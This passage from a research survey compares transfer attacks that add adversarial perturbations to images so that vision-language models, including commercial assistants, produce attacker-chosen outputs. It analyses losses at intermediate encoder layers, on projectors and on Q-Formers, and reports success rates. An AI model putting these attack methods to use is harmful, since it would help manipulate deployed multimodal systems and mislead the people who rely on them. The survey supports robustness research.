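| ALBEF | 92.2% | 24.5% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| TCL | 35.1% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| CLIP, transformer | 3.3% | 4.8% | 69.6% | 13.5% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 89.5% |

When two encoders shared CLIP's training goal but had different architectures, adversarial images made on one fooled the other in only 6% to 13% of cases. Inkawhich and colleagues used a larger budget and added momentum and random resizing, so the two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Plain PGD mainly gives a lower limit on transfer. The stronger attacks in Yu and colleagues' comparison also replace a word in the caption, so their higher rates don't measure the effect of the image alone. Replacing the word fooled the convolutional CLIP model in 30.6% of cases even without a change to the image.

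The overfitting that middle-layer losses were meant to reduce also occurs between these models. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack whose last step changes the caption again to push it further from the altered image on the surrogate, ALBEF. Leaving out this step weakened the attack on ALBEF's own similarity measure but raised its success on CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%, so, as with ILA, the version that did best on the surrogate did not transfer best.

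Ren and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier attacks and Yu and colleagues with eight, but neither comparison includes ILA, Dispersion Reduction, FIA or NAA. None of these direct tests or encoder comparisons used SigLIP or EVA-CLIP to compute adversarial images. Their evidence on older middle-layer losses is limited to CLIP and covers only the distance loss and Dispersion Reduction, with the doubt about the latter's sign. We can still only infer how the projection and importance-weighted losses would perform on any of the three encoder families.

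## Matching features at several intermediate encoder blocks

Hu and colleagues got their best transfer by attacking every layer of CLIP at once. Their attack was untargeted, so it only had to push features away from their clean values. A targeted attack also needs something to move the features toward at each depth. Most targeted attacks on vision-language models avoid this by using only the encoder's output. As recently as October 2026, Jia and colleagues described the usual method as matching global features, often the class token.

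Two attacks from 2026, SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack, match a target at several encoder blocks instead. The two papers share three authors, so their results are not fully independent.

### SGHA-Attack

In SGHA-Attack, from February 2026, Wang and colleagues start from a target sentence. An image generator makes a pool of pictures of that sentence, and the attack keeps the five whose pooled vectors are closest to the sentence's vector, u. These five pictures, the anchors, provide targets at every depth. With CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, the loss is

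L = L_text + L_anchor + 1.5 · L_feat + 2.5 · L_mid

L_text is the cosine distance between the pooled output and u. L_anchor is a weighted average of the distances between the pooled output and those of the anchors. The weights are nearly equal, although the paper presents them as a way to emphasize the most relevant anchors. Each weight is proportional to exp(s/5), where s is the anchor's similarity to the sentence. If the best anchor has a similarity of 0.35 and the worst 0.25, their weights differ by a factor of exp(0.02), or about 2%.

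L_feat compares features inside the encoder. For each chosen block b, it adds

D(c(b), c_t(b)) + 0.7 · D(p(b), p_t(b))

where p(b) is the mean of the patch tokens after block b, and c_t(b) and p_t(b) are the corresponding averages over the anchors. Taking the mean avoids having to decide which patch of the photograph should match which patch of the target. It also brings back the loophole of pooled losses, because differences between tokens can cancel in a mean. Using several depths should make this harder. Tokens that cancel after block 7 then pass through feed-forward networks that transform each one separately, so they will usually no longer cancel after block 9.

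L_mid compares intermediate image features with the sentence. It passes c(b) through the projection that CLIP normally applies only after the last block, and does the same with the text encoder's features at the corresponding depth. The attack minimizes the cosine distance between the two projected features. CLIP's training fits these projections to the final blocks' output, so a projected class token from block 7 may not have a meaningful position in the shared space.

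### What the intermediate features add

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of the four terms on 1,000 pairs of photographs and target sentences, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table gives targeted success rates. UniDiffuser is a diffusion model that can also write captions.

| Terms in the loss | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
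| Text, anchors | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Text, intermediate features | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Text, projected class tokens (L_mid) | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Text, anchors, intermediate features | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Text, anchors, projected class tokens | 83.7% | 85.1% | 65.3% |
| All four | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The cleanest test of intermediate-block matching on LLaVA compares two versions that both use the target sentence and the same five anchor pictures. Matching the pictures at intermediate blocks raised the success rate from 66.1% to 96.2%. Adding intermediate features to the text loss alone gave a larger gain, from 27.6% to 92.9%, but that step also introduced the anchor pictures, since the text loss compares the adversarial image only with a sentence. Adding the pictures without intermediate blocks had already raised the rate to 66.1%.

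The difference is 30 points on LLaVA, 12 on BLIP-2 and 6 on UniDiffuser. LLaVA had the most room to improve, but the models rank in the same order by the share of remaining failures that the intermediate features eliminated: 89% on LLaVA, 74% on BLIP-2 and 33% on UniDiffuser.

The projected class tokens added much less. Once the anchors were in the loss, adding L_mid changed the rate by between −1.0 and +1.8 points. Adding it to all the other terms raised the rate by 0.2 points on LLaVA and lowered it by 1.0 on BLIP-2. L_mid helped a lot when added to the text loss alone, so it must carry some information about the target, but apparently little that the anchors don't already provide. Wang and colleagues call their components complementary. These figures support that claim for the anchors and the intermediate features, but hardly for L_mid.

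L_mid uses only class tokens, whereas L_feat also uses patch tokens. The difference in their results may therefore mean that patch tokens contribute most to the attack at intermediate depths. But the two terms also have different targets, a sentence and a set of pictures, so this test can't show whether the patch tokens are responsible.

It also doesn't show that depth itself causes the gain. SGHA-Attack uses blocks 14, 18 and 22 of ViT-L's 24 blocks. LLaVA's projector receives the patch tokens from block 23, so the deepest of the three losses constrains features right next to the ones the victim uses. Some of the 30 points could come from that proximity. A run with the loss on block 22 or 23 alone would separate the two explanations for LLaVA.

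### Open models and commercial models

The open-model results probably come from a gray-box setting. Wang and colleagues specify separate blocks for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G, the sizes of the victims' own encoders, though they don't name the surrogate for each open victim. Their results for AttackVLM also suggest a gray-box setting. When Zhao and colleagues introduced that attack, it raised LLaVA's CLIP score only from 0.388 to 0.400. In the SGHA-Attack tests, with the same budget and number of steps, it raised the score from 0.359 to 0.585. A surrogate that matches the victim's encoder would explain the difference.

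Adversarial images transfer much better when the target's vision encoder matches the one used to craft them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested untargeted attacks on versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders. The images transferred well between CLIP-based encoders but poorly between unrelated ones, even when the versions shared a language model. SGHA-Attack's 73.4% on LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 15.6% for AttackVLM, may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar encoders.

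To attack commercial models, Wang and colleagues added their method to M-Attack's framework, with three CLIP encoders as surrogates. The table gives targeted success rates on 100 pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack, 8/255 | SGHA-Attack, 8/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | SGHA-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 20% | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 3% | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 26% |

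These gains are better evidence of transfer, but they combine the effects of the sentence, the five anchors and the intermediate blocks. The open-model results suggest how much each contributed. AttackVLM, which matches a single picture, reached 61.0% on LLaVA and 82.8% on BLIP-2, while the version with the sentence and five anchors reached 66.1% and 83.3%. So the extra pictures contributed little on those two models, and the intermediate blocks contributed much more. If the same holds for GPT-4o, most of its 32-point gain at 16/255 comes from the intermediate blocks, but confirming that would require an ablation on GPT-4o.

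The extra terms add computing time. SGHA-Attack took 6.6 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 2.9 for AttackVLM and 7.3 for M-Attack.

### Which blocks SGHA-Attack uses

Wang and colleagues chose the blocks by testing combinations on UniDiffuser, with a 12-block ViT-B encoder. Matching several blocks always beat matching one, and three blocks worked best. The deepest consecutive blocks did worse than blocks spread over the later half of the encoder, and the best set was blocks 7, 9 and 11.

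Matching features at the last three blocks is probably redundant, because neighboring blocks hold similar features and so impose nearly the same constraint. Blocks from the first half, like the early layers of image classifiers, may carry too little information about the target.

For larger encoders, the rule keeps the relative depth constant. Blocks 7, 9 and 11 of 12 lie at 58%, 75% and 92% of the encoder's depth, as do blocks 14, 18 and 22 of 24. For ViT-G, which has 40 blocks, the rule gives blocks 23, 30 and 37. Wang and colleagues report that these choices also beat other heuristic choices on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. This is a modest reason to match a ViT-B block to the EVA-CLIP block at the same relative depth, rather than the one with the same number.

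### PRAF-Attack: ranking layers by their gradients

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which chooses the blocks separately for each pair of photograph and target picture instead of using the same blocks for every image. The attack keeps M-Attack's random crops and pooled loss and uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B. It runs the optimization in three stages, raising the target picture's resolution from 56 pixels to 112 and then to the full 224.

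PRAF-Attack ranks each candidate layer by the cosine similarity between two gradients, both taken with respect to the pixels of the clean photograph. The first is the gradient of the pooled loss, averaged over all five surrogates. The second is the gradient of that layer's own loss, which is the cosine distance between the photograph's mean patch tokens and the target's at that layer.

Take an image with only three pixel values, and suppose the pooled loss has the gradient (3, 4, 0).

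| Layer | Gradient of its loss | Cosine with (3, 4, 0) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 1 |
| B | (0, 5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 | 2 |
| C | (0, 3, 4) | 12/25 = 0.48 | 3 |

Gradient length doesn't affect the ranking, so layer B would still rank second if its gradient were (0, 50, 0). PRAF-Attack keeps the layers ranked 1, 3 and 5 to avoid redundant neighbors. With only three layers, it would keep A and C.

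This rule may often select blocks similar to SGHA-Attack's. If agreement rose steadily with depth and block 11 was the deepest candidate, ranks 1, 3 and 5 would be blocks 11, 9 and 7. But the ranking can differ from that order, and it can favor some surrogates over others.

PRAF-Attack repeats the ranking at the start of each of its three stages, but the formulas always use the clean photograph and the full-resolution target, so they don't account for the attack's progress. Without random cropping in this step, all three rankings would be identical.

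The paper also describes the ranking in two incompatible ways. The method section and the algorithm use gradients, as above, but the ablation discussion says layers are ranked by how similar the clean photograph's features are to the target's. That rule would favor layers where the two pictures already look alike and there is least left to change. The gradient version probably produced the results, since the step-by-step algorithm includes it, but anyone reproducing the attack should check both.

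### What an agreeing layer can add

Choosing layers for their agreement with the pooled loss seems to work against the purpose of adding them. In the example, combining the pooled gradient with that of layer A, the top-ranked layer, gives (7, 7, 0). PGD uses only the signs, so the step is the same as with the pooled loss alone. Only layer C, which agrees least with the pooled loss, changes the step. Combining its gradient with the pooled one gives (3, 7, 4), so the third pixel value changes too.

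In a real attack, a 224×224 color image has 150,528 pixel values, and cosines between gradients of different losses are probably far below 0.96. With a cosine of 0.3, for example, 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the squared length of a layer's gradient is orthogonal to the pooled gradient. A layer can therefore rank first and still contribute mostly new directions. The ranking would then mainly exclude layers whose loss conflicts with the pooled target.

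The agreement also applies only at the start. The gradient of the pooled loss changes as that loss falls, while the loss at an intermediate layer may still be far from its minimum.

Wang and colleagues give a different reason, which is that agreement between gradients identifies features that transfer. But they also argue that attacks on the final layer transfer poorly because they overfit the surrogate. If so, agreement with a final-layer loss is an odd test of transferability. Averaging the pooled gradient over five surrogates partly answers this objection, because a layer whose gradient agrees with the average is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one encoder. Testing the explanation would require comparing the ranking with a fixed set of blocks, such as SGHA-Attack's, on the same surrogates, but SGHA-Attack isn't among the paper's seven baselines.

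### Using only the best-matching patches

At the selected layers, PRAF-Attack matches the class tokens and the individual patch tokens. It compares patches at the same position and keeps the 60% with the highest cosine similarity. For example, if five patches have similarities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, the attack keeps the first three, and the patch loss is 1 − (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.47. The other two patches don't affect the loss at this step, but they can be selected later because the attack repeats the selection at every step.

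The filter is a faster alternative to FOA-Attack's optimal transport, which searches for the best pairing of patch clusters. PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack and 245 for FOA-Attack.

In tests, the targeted attack worked better when the filter kept the 60% of patches most similar to the target than when it kept all of them, even though the discarded patches are the ones that most need to change. Keeping the most similar patches also worked better than keeping the least similar ones at every ratio. Within a limited pixel budget, improving partial matches seems more effective than forcing unrelated regions together. Keeping 30% or fewer weakened the attack, presumably because too little of the target remained.

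### The PRAF-Attack ablation

Wang and colleagues removed each component in turn and tested the result on 100 pairs at 16/255.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92% | 94% | 69% | 76% | 76% | 81.4% |
| Without gradual resolution | 88% | 93% | 68% | 70% | 69% | 77.6% |
| Without patch filtering | 86% | 90% | 64% | 73% | 68% | 76.2% |
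| Without layer selection | 77% | 90% | 36% | 51% | 60% | 62.8% |

Removing layer selection hurt the attack by far the most, lowering its score on GPT-5.4 by 33 points to 36%. That version may have used intermediate layers chosen in some other way, or none at all. The second reading fits the other results better, because 36% is close to the 37% and 38% that two final-layer attacks, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, reached in the main comparison. If so, the 18.6-point drop in the average measures the value of matching intermediate layers at all, not the value of ranking them. A separate test does show that the layers ranked 1, 3 and 5 work better than the top three, which agrees with SGHA-Attack's finding that spaced blocks work better than consecutive ones.

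Removing layer selection from PRAF-Attack lowered its score on LLaVA-1.6 by only 4 points, whereas in the SGHA-Attack tests intermediate features helped most on LLaVA. PRAF-Attack uses twice the pixel budget and five surrogates, so its pooled loss may have left less room for improvement. The score fell more on Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder, and on the three commercial models. This is consistent with intermediate features helping most when the victim's encoder differs from the surrogates, but the commercial models' encoders are unknown.

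Another test varied the weights of class and patch tokens at the selected layers, with a constant total of 2.

| Class weight | Patch weight | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 85% | 88% | 82% | 92% | 86.75% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 86% | 93% | 88% | 92% | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 92% | 98% | 94% | 91% | 93.75% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 91% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 91.75% |

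Patch tokens alone did better than class tokens alone on three of the four models and equally well on InternVL3.5. Mixing the two gained another 2 points on average, which is too little to matter with 100 pairs. Wang and colleagues attribute this small gain to the class token, which they say preserves the overall meaning of the image. But every variant tested also includes the final pooled loss, so the attack already has a term for that.

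Assuming the version without layer selection had no intermediate loss, adding one on class tokens lowered the rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 90% to 82% but raised it on Qwen2.5-VL from 77% to 85%. SGHA-Attack's projected class tokens also gave no gain on LLaVA once the anchors were in place. These results give reason to doubt that class-token losses at more layers help against LLaVA, whose language model relies on patch tokens.

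### Depth or patch tokens

Since patch tokens account for much of the benefit, a patch-token loss on the last layer might work as well as matching several intermediate blocks. The closest available test compares PRAF-Attack with FOA-Attack, which matches patch tokens at that layer. Wang and colleagues tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs, using the same five surrogates as PRAF-Attack. MPCAttack, which combines visual and textual features from several kinds of model, uses these surrogates by default.

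| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 69.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 86.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 70.1% | 74.9% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 70.6% | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.4% | 69.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 85.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 66.1% | 67.2% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 86.1% |

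FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by 1 to 8 points, and PRAF-Attack beat it by 14 to 25. Gradual resolution explains little of the larger gain, since removing it lowered the score by only 4 points in the ablation. Matching patches at intermediate layers therefore appears to help much more than matching them at the last layer. However, FOA-Attack and PRAF-Attack also pair patches differently, so the comparison is not controlled. A controlled test would run PRAF-Attack's filtered patch loss on the last block alone.

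A plausible explanation is that CLIP's training never uses the last block's patch tokens, so those tokens may represent a target picture's content poorly. This would apply to the three CLIP surrogates but not necessarily to DINOv2 or InternVL3-1B.

PRAF-Attack leads the best rival in each row by 5.5 to 10.4 points. Its lead over M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 was larger when those three ran with their default surrogates, which are all CLIP encoders. Adding the other two surrogates improved M-Attack by 8 to 11 points on most victim models and by 23 on InternVL3-78B, which belongs to the same model family as one of those two surrogates.

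PRAF-Attack reached 60.8% on GPT-5.4, compared with 38.3% for MPCAttack. The gap was only 2 points on Claude 4.6 (69.2% and 67.1%) and 4 points on Claude 4.7. The large gain on GPT-5.4 matches the large drop on that model in the ablation, but the value of intermediate layers evidently varies a lot between commercial systems.

### Attention maps and value vectors

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* targets an encoder's attention weights directly. Its untargeted loss multiplies each attention weight between two patches in the clean image by the corresponding weight in the altered image, averages the products within each attention head, and sums these averages across heads. Suppose a patch distributes its attention over three patches as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the altered image leaves these weights unchanged, the products sum to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If the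 weights become (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the products sum to 0.17. Minimizing the loss therefore draws attention away from the patches that originally received most of it.

This works well with a matching encoder. On a version of BLIP-2 with a CLIP ViT-L encoder, the attention loss lowered the CIDEr captioning score on COCO from 129.1 to 7.9 at 8/255. A loss on the encoder's embedding lowered it to 19.4, and the two losses together lowered it to 7.2. On ImageNet classification with CLIP, the embedding loss was slightly stronger, probably because a classifier depends less on the relations between patches.

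The advantage disappeared when the images were tested on other models. The table shows how often images computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 prevented those models from ranking a correct caption first on Flickr30K.

| Loss | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 2.6% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Embedding | 2.9% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Both | 2.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% |

When the models searched for images by caption instead, the attention loss was ahead only on ALBEF, by 0.2 points. All these rates are so low that a difference between the losses would have been hard to detect. The test also used retrieval models rather than chat models. Still, a failure to transfer would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that CLIP and LLaVA attend to largely different patches.

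This result has limited bearing on SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack because the attention loss is untargeted and uses only the last layer, chosen after earlier layers did slightly worse in preliminary tests. The result does suggest that placing a loss inside the encoder isn't enough to make it transfer better, and that what the loss compares also matters.

Attention also uses value vectors, which hold the content that the attention weights combine. *V-Attack* (2025) targets these vectors instead of the finished patch tokens. According to *GeoThreat* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that interpret satellite images, it does so to control more finely what changes in the victim's answer, because patch tokens mix information from many places. V-Attack scored 0.453 on a visual question-answering test, compared with 0.363 for M-Attack. This result is consistent with content transferring better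 than attention patterns, but the two attacks differ in other ways and the test doesn't compare depths.

Layer choice made less difference in an attack on a whole vision-language model. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) compared early, middle and final groups of layers, using MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 as the surrogate. On MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, the success rate was 90.2% for the middle layers, 89.2% for the early and 87.3% for the final. The two models are closely related, so the difference might be larger on a less similar victim model.

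## Matching projector and Q-Former outputs

The losses discussed so far are all computed inside the encoder. An attacker who also has a projector can compute the loss on the projector's output, V, which the language model receives. How this differs from a loss on patch tokens depends on the projector. LLaVA's projector transforms each patch token separately, while a Q-Former condenses all of them into a few new vectors.

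### Linear projectors

Take a projector that consists of a single matrix W and turns each patch token p into a visual token Wp. Let d = p − p_t be the difference between a token of the altered image and the target token paired with it. Before the projector, the squared distance between the two is dᵀd. After it, the squared distance is

‖Wp − Wp_t‖² = ‖Wd‖² = dᵀ(WᵀW)d

A loss on V is therefore a loss on patch tokens, weighted by the matrix WᵀW. Each visual token still corresponds to one patch, so in a targeted attack the attacker still has to choose which patch should match which.

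Suppose each token holds only two numbers and the projector W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). W triples the first number and divides the second by ten, and WᵀW has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 0.01). The last column of the table uses a second projector, W′, with the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 3).

| Remaining difference, d | Squared distance on patch tokens | After W | After W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
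| (0, 5) | 25 | 0.25 | 225 |

The patch-token loss is lower for the first difference, but the projector loss, computed after W, is lower for the second. If the victim uses W, the projector loss is the better one to use, because very little of the second number reaches the victim's language model. For d = (1, 1), the gradient with respect to the token is (2, 2) for the patch-token loss and (18, 0.02) for the projector loss, so an optimizer using the projector loss would change almost only the first number.

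Cosine losses change similarly. The tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but W maps them to (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

If W stretched every direction equally, the projector loss would equal the patch-token loss times a constant. Real projectors fall in between. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For a single matrix with that value, the direction it stretches least would still have a weight of about 0.36 (0.597²). How uneven the weights are also depends on the largest singular value.

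### Nonlinear projectors and what two models share

LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. If a token p changes by a small Δp, the projector's output changes by about J(p)Δp, where J(p) is the projector's matrix of derivatives at p. The weights become J(p)ᵀJ(p), so they differ between patches and change as the attack alters the tokens.

The nonlinearity can also block the gradient for changes that would help the attack. Suppose part of the projector computes max(0, p₁ − 1), where p₁ is the token's first number. At p₁ = 0.5, the result and its gradient are both 0, although raising p₁ to 2 would change the result to 1. A projector loss therefore provides no gradient through this part for changing p₁, whereas a patch-token loss may provide one. Smoother functions reduce this effect but don't remove it.

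Attacking the projector makes the loss weight each change by its effect on the language model's input, but the projector is the module a victim is least likely to share. In the table, an attack on W could stop at d = (0, 5) with a loss of 0.25, while a victim with W′ would still be at a squared distance of 225 from the target.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared features before and after the projector in several models and suggests that the projector prevents image attacks from transferring. However, two projectors can produce very different outputs and still weight patch tokens the same way. If their matrices are W and W′ = RW, where R is a rotation, the outputs have different coordinates, but W′ᵀW′ = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW, so both give the same squared-distance loss. This equivalence only helps when the models share an encoder, because otherwise the patch tokens themselves have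 different coordinates.

One way to rely less on a particular projector is to vary it during the attack. DynVLA (2025) does this by perturbing the surrogate's vision-language connector.

### How a Q-Former reads an image

A Q-Former's 32 learned queries start out the same for every image. In a cross-attention layer, query i, with current value h_i, gives each encoder token p_j a weight

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₗ exp(s_il), with s_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K p_j) / √m

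where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and m is the length of the vectors they produce. The query then collects the weighted sum

z_i = Σⱼ a_ij W_V p_j

and adds it to h_i.

The Q-Former outputs one vector per query regardless of the number of patches, so there is no need to pair patches. Suppose a query has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three patches, the first of which shows a dog. These scores give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the dog moves to the third patch, the large weight moves with it and the weighted sum stays the same. With real patch tokens the sum would change slightly, because they also carry some information about position. An attacker can therefore compare a query's output for the altered image with the same query's output for the target picture, wherever the dog is in either one.

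Pairing outputs by query works well only if each query attends to similar content in both images, but a query may attend to the dog in one and the background in the other. As with pooled losses, changes to different patches can also cancel within a query's sum. This is less of a problem here because the changes would have to cancel in 32 differently weighted sums instead of one.

### IPGA

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), which uses a Q-Former that has completed only the first of its two training stages, together with the matching encoder. "Intermediate" refers to this point in training, not to a layer. In the first stage, the Q-Former learns from image-text pairs, with the encoder frozen and no language model attached.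 In the second, it learns to produce input for a frozen language model.

Cao and colleagues argue that this version transfers better because it isn't yet adapted to any particular language model. Their ablations don't vary the training stage, so they don't test this claim.

The target is a sentence, and the loss reuses the three objectives of the first stage. The contrastive term compares query outputs with text vectors. Let s_t be the highest cosine between any query output and the target sentence, and s_c the highest with a caption of the original image. Then

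L_contrast = γ · max(s_c − s_t, 0) − s_t

With γ = 1, s_c = 0.5 and s_t = 0.2, the loss is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Once s_t exceeds s_c, the first term is zero and the attack only pulls toward the target.

The matching term uses a classifier that predicts whether an image and a text belong together, and optimizes the altered image so that the classifier accepts it with the target sentence and rejects it with the original caption. The generation term raises the probability that the Q-Former's small text transformer writes the target sentence, without involving the victim's language model. Unlike the contrastive term, it starts lowering the probability of the original caption only after the target sentence becomes more likely than the caption.

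For attacks on the whole image, IPGA adds a pooled loss between the encoder's image vector and the two texts:

L_IPGA = 0.25 · L_Q-Former + 0.75 · L_encoder

where L_Q-Former is the sum of the three terms. These weights don't show which part dominates, because the generation loss can be several units while a cosine never exceeds 1.

Some attacks should change one detail, such as the color of a house, and leave the rest alone. For these, Cao and colleagues describe using the Q-Former loss without the pooled term and add a penalty called Residual Query Alignment. It finds the three query outputs closest to the target sentence and lets them change freely. For the other 29, it adds

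0.0001 · Σ ‖q_i(x + δ) − q_i(x)‖²

where q_i is the output of query i, so those outputs stay near their clean values. In one example, the attack changes a brown house to red in a picture that also shows a snowsuit. The highest similarity between a query output and "red" rose from 0.179 to 0.356, while the similarity to "snowsuit" stayed stable. Allowing more than three free queries protected the rest of the image less well and didn't raise the success rate further.

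### IPGA against pooled attacks

Cao and colleagues ran 200 steps at 8/255. They compared IPGA with AttackVLM and Chain-of-Attack, a pooled attack that recaptions the altered image at every step. The table gives CLIP scores between the victim's caption and the target sentence for 1,000 images.

| Victim | Projector | No attack | AttackVLM | Chain-of-Attack | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 0.476 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.827 |
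| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 0.491 | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.806 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 0.405 | 0.693 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| LLaVA | Linear | 0.447 | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Linear | 0.430 | 0.618 | 0.599 | 0.631 |

This test is gray-box because every surrogate used the victim's own encoder, although Cao and colleagues call it black-box. IPGA beat the best pooled attack by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three models with a Q-Former and by 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two. The Q-Former loss appears to help most when the victim has a related Q-Former, but the two groups also have different encoders, which could contribute to the difference.

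The second test used questions about details. Each cell gives the share of target questions that the victim answered as the attacker wanted, followed by the victim's accuracy on an unrelated question about the same image.

| Victim | AttackVLM, sentence target | Chain-of-Attack | IPGA | IPGA with residual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 70.2% / 70.3% | 81.6% / 60.9% | 83.0% / 80.6% | 83.3% / 85.2% |
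| InstructBLIP | 59.4% / 80.3% | 76.8% / 70.1% | 83.2% / 80.5% | 85.8% / 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.0% / 70.3% | 64.6% / 65.9% | 66.6% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 47.0% / 74.7% | 61.2% / 64.6% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 65.5% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40.2% / 78.4% | 51.6% / 74.0% | 53.9% / 82.3% | 52.4% / 83.4% |

IPGA's success rate was only 1 to 6 points above Chain-of-Attack's, but it did much less damage to the unrelated answers. Its lead was no larger on the models with a Q-Former. Residual alignment further reduced the damage to unrelated answers on all five models, but it lowered the success rate by about one point on the two LLaVA models.

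These results don't isolate the effect of attacking the projector. The generation term contributed most to the Q-Former loss, and none of the pooled baselines trains the image to produce a sentence. Part of IPGA's advantage may therefore come from that objective rather than from the stage where it is applied. IPGA took 61 seconds per image, compared with 26 for AttackVLM and 94 for Chain-of-Attack.

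### Direct comparisons of projector and encoder losses

A search found no 2026 work that directly compares projector and encoder losses. The closest comparison is *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which minimizes the squared distance between the Q-Former outputs of the altered image and a generated target image. It uses InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which also takes the prompt as input. Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's prompt, the attack uses GPT-4 to infer one from the target text and rephrase it, then samples from these versions at random.

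The table gives targeted success rates on BLIP-2 for 1,000 images at 8/255. All the attacks used BLIP-2's encoder.

| Loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| Pooled output, sentence target | 40.1% |
| Pooled output, picture target | 41.4% |
| Q-Former outputs, one prompt | 32.4% |
| Q-Former outputs, ten prompts | 47.2% |
| Q-Former outputs with one prompt, plus pooled output | 50.4% |
| Q-Former outputs with ten prompts, plus pooled output | 51.9% |

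With a single prompt, the Q-Former loss did 9 points worse than the pooled loss with the same kind of target, even though BLIP-2 also has a Q-Former. A likely reason is that the optimizer fitted the image to one prompt, which BLIP-2's Q-Former processes differently. With varied prompts, the Q-Former loss did about 6 points better than the pooled loss.

Adding a pooled term to the single-prompt version helped even more, with a gain of 18 points. With that term included, extra prompts added only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The pooled term and the varied prompts seem to correct the same weakness.

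In other experiments, combining the two stages' losses also worked better than using either alone. When Cao and colleagues varied the share of the Q-Former loss in IPGA from 0 to 1, captions came closest to the target at 0.25.

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an encoder loss, a projector loss and both together on models that answer questions about videos. With BLIP-2 as the surrogate, each loss worked alone, and the two worked better together. The encoder loss covers averages over time and over space, so it constrains more than a loss on a single pooled vector would.

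### Victims with related or unfamiliar encoders

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted attack of the same name that pushes the Q-Former's outputs away from their values for the clean image while the Q-Former reads random questions unrelated to the image. With 25 such questions, the attack lowered InstructBLIP's question-answering score from 78.0 to 44.1, while an attack using a loss on the language model's answers lowered it to 54.5.

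Within the BLIP-2 family, these images kept almost all of their effect when transferred between models. InstructBLIP's Vicuna-7B version scored 44.9 on images computed on that same version with ten random questions, and 43.4 to 48.1 on images computed on seven other versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with different language models. These models have the same type of encoder and related Q-Formers, so images computed with a projector loss can transfer to a model with a different language model when the earlier parts match.

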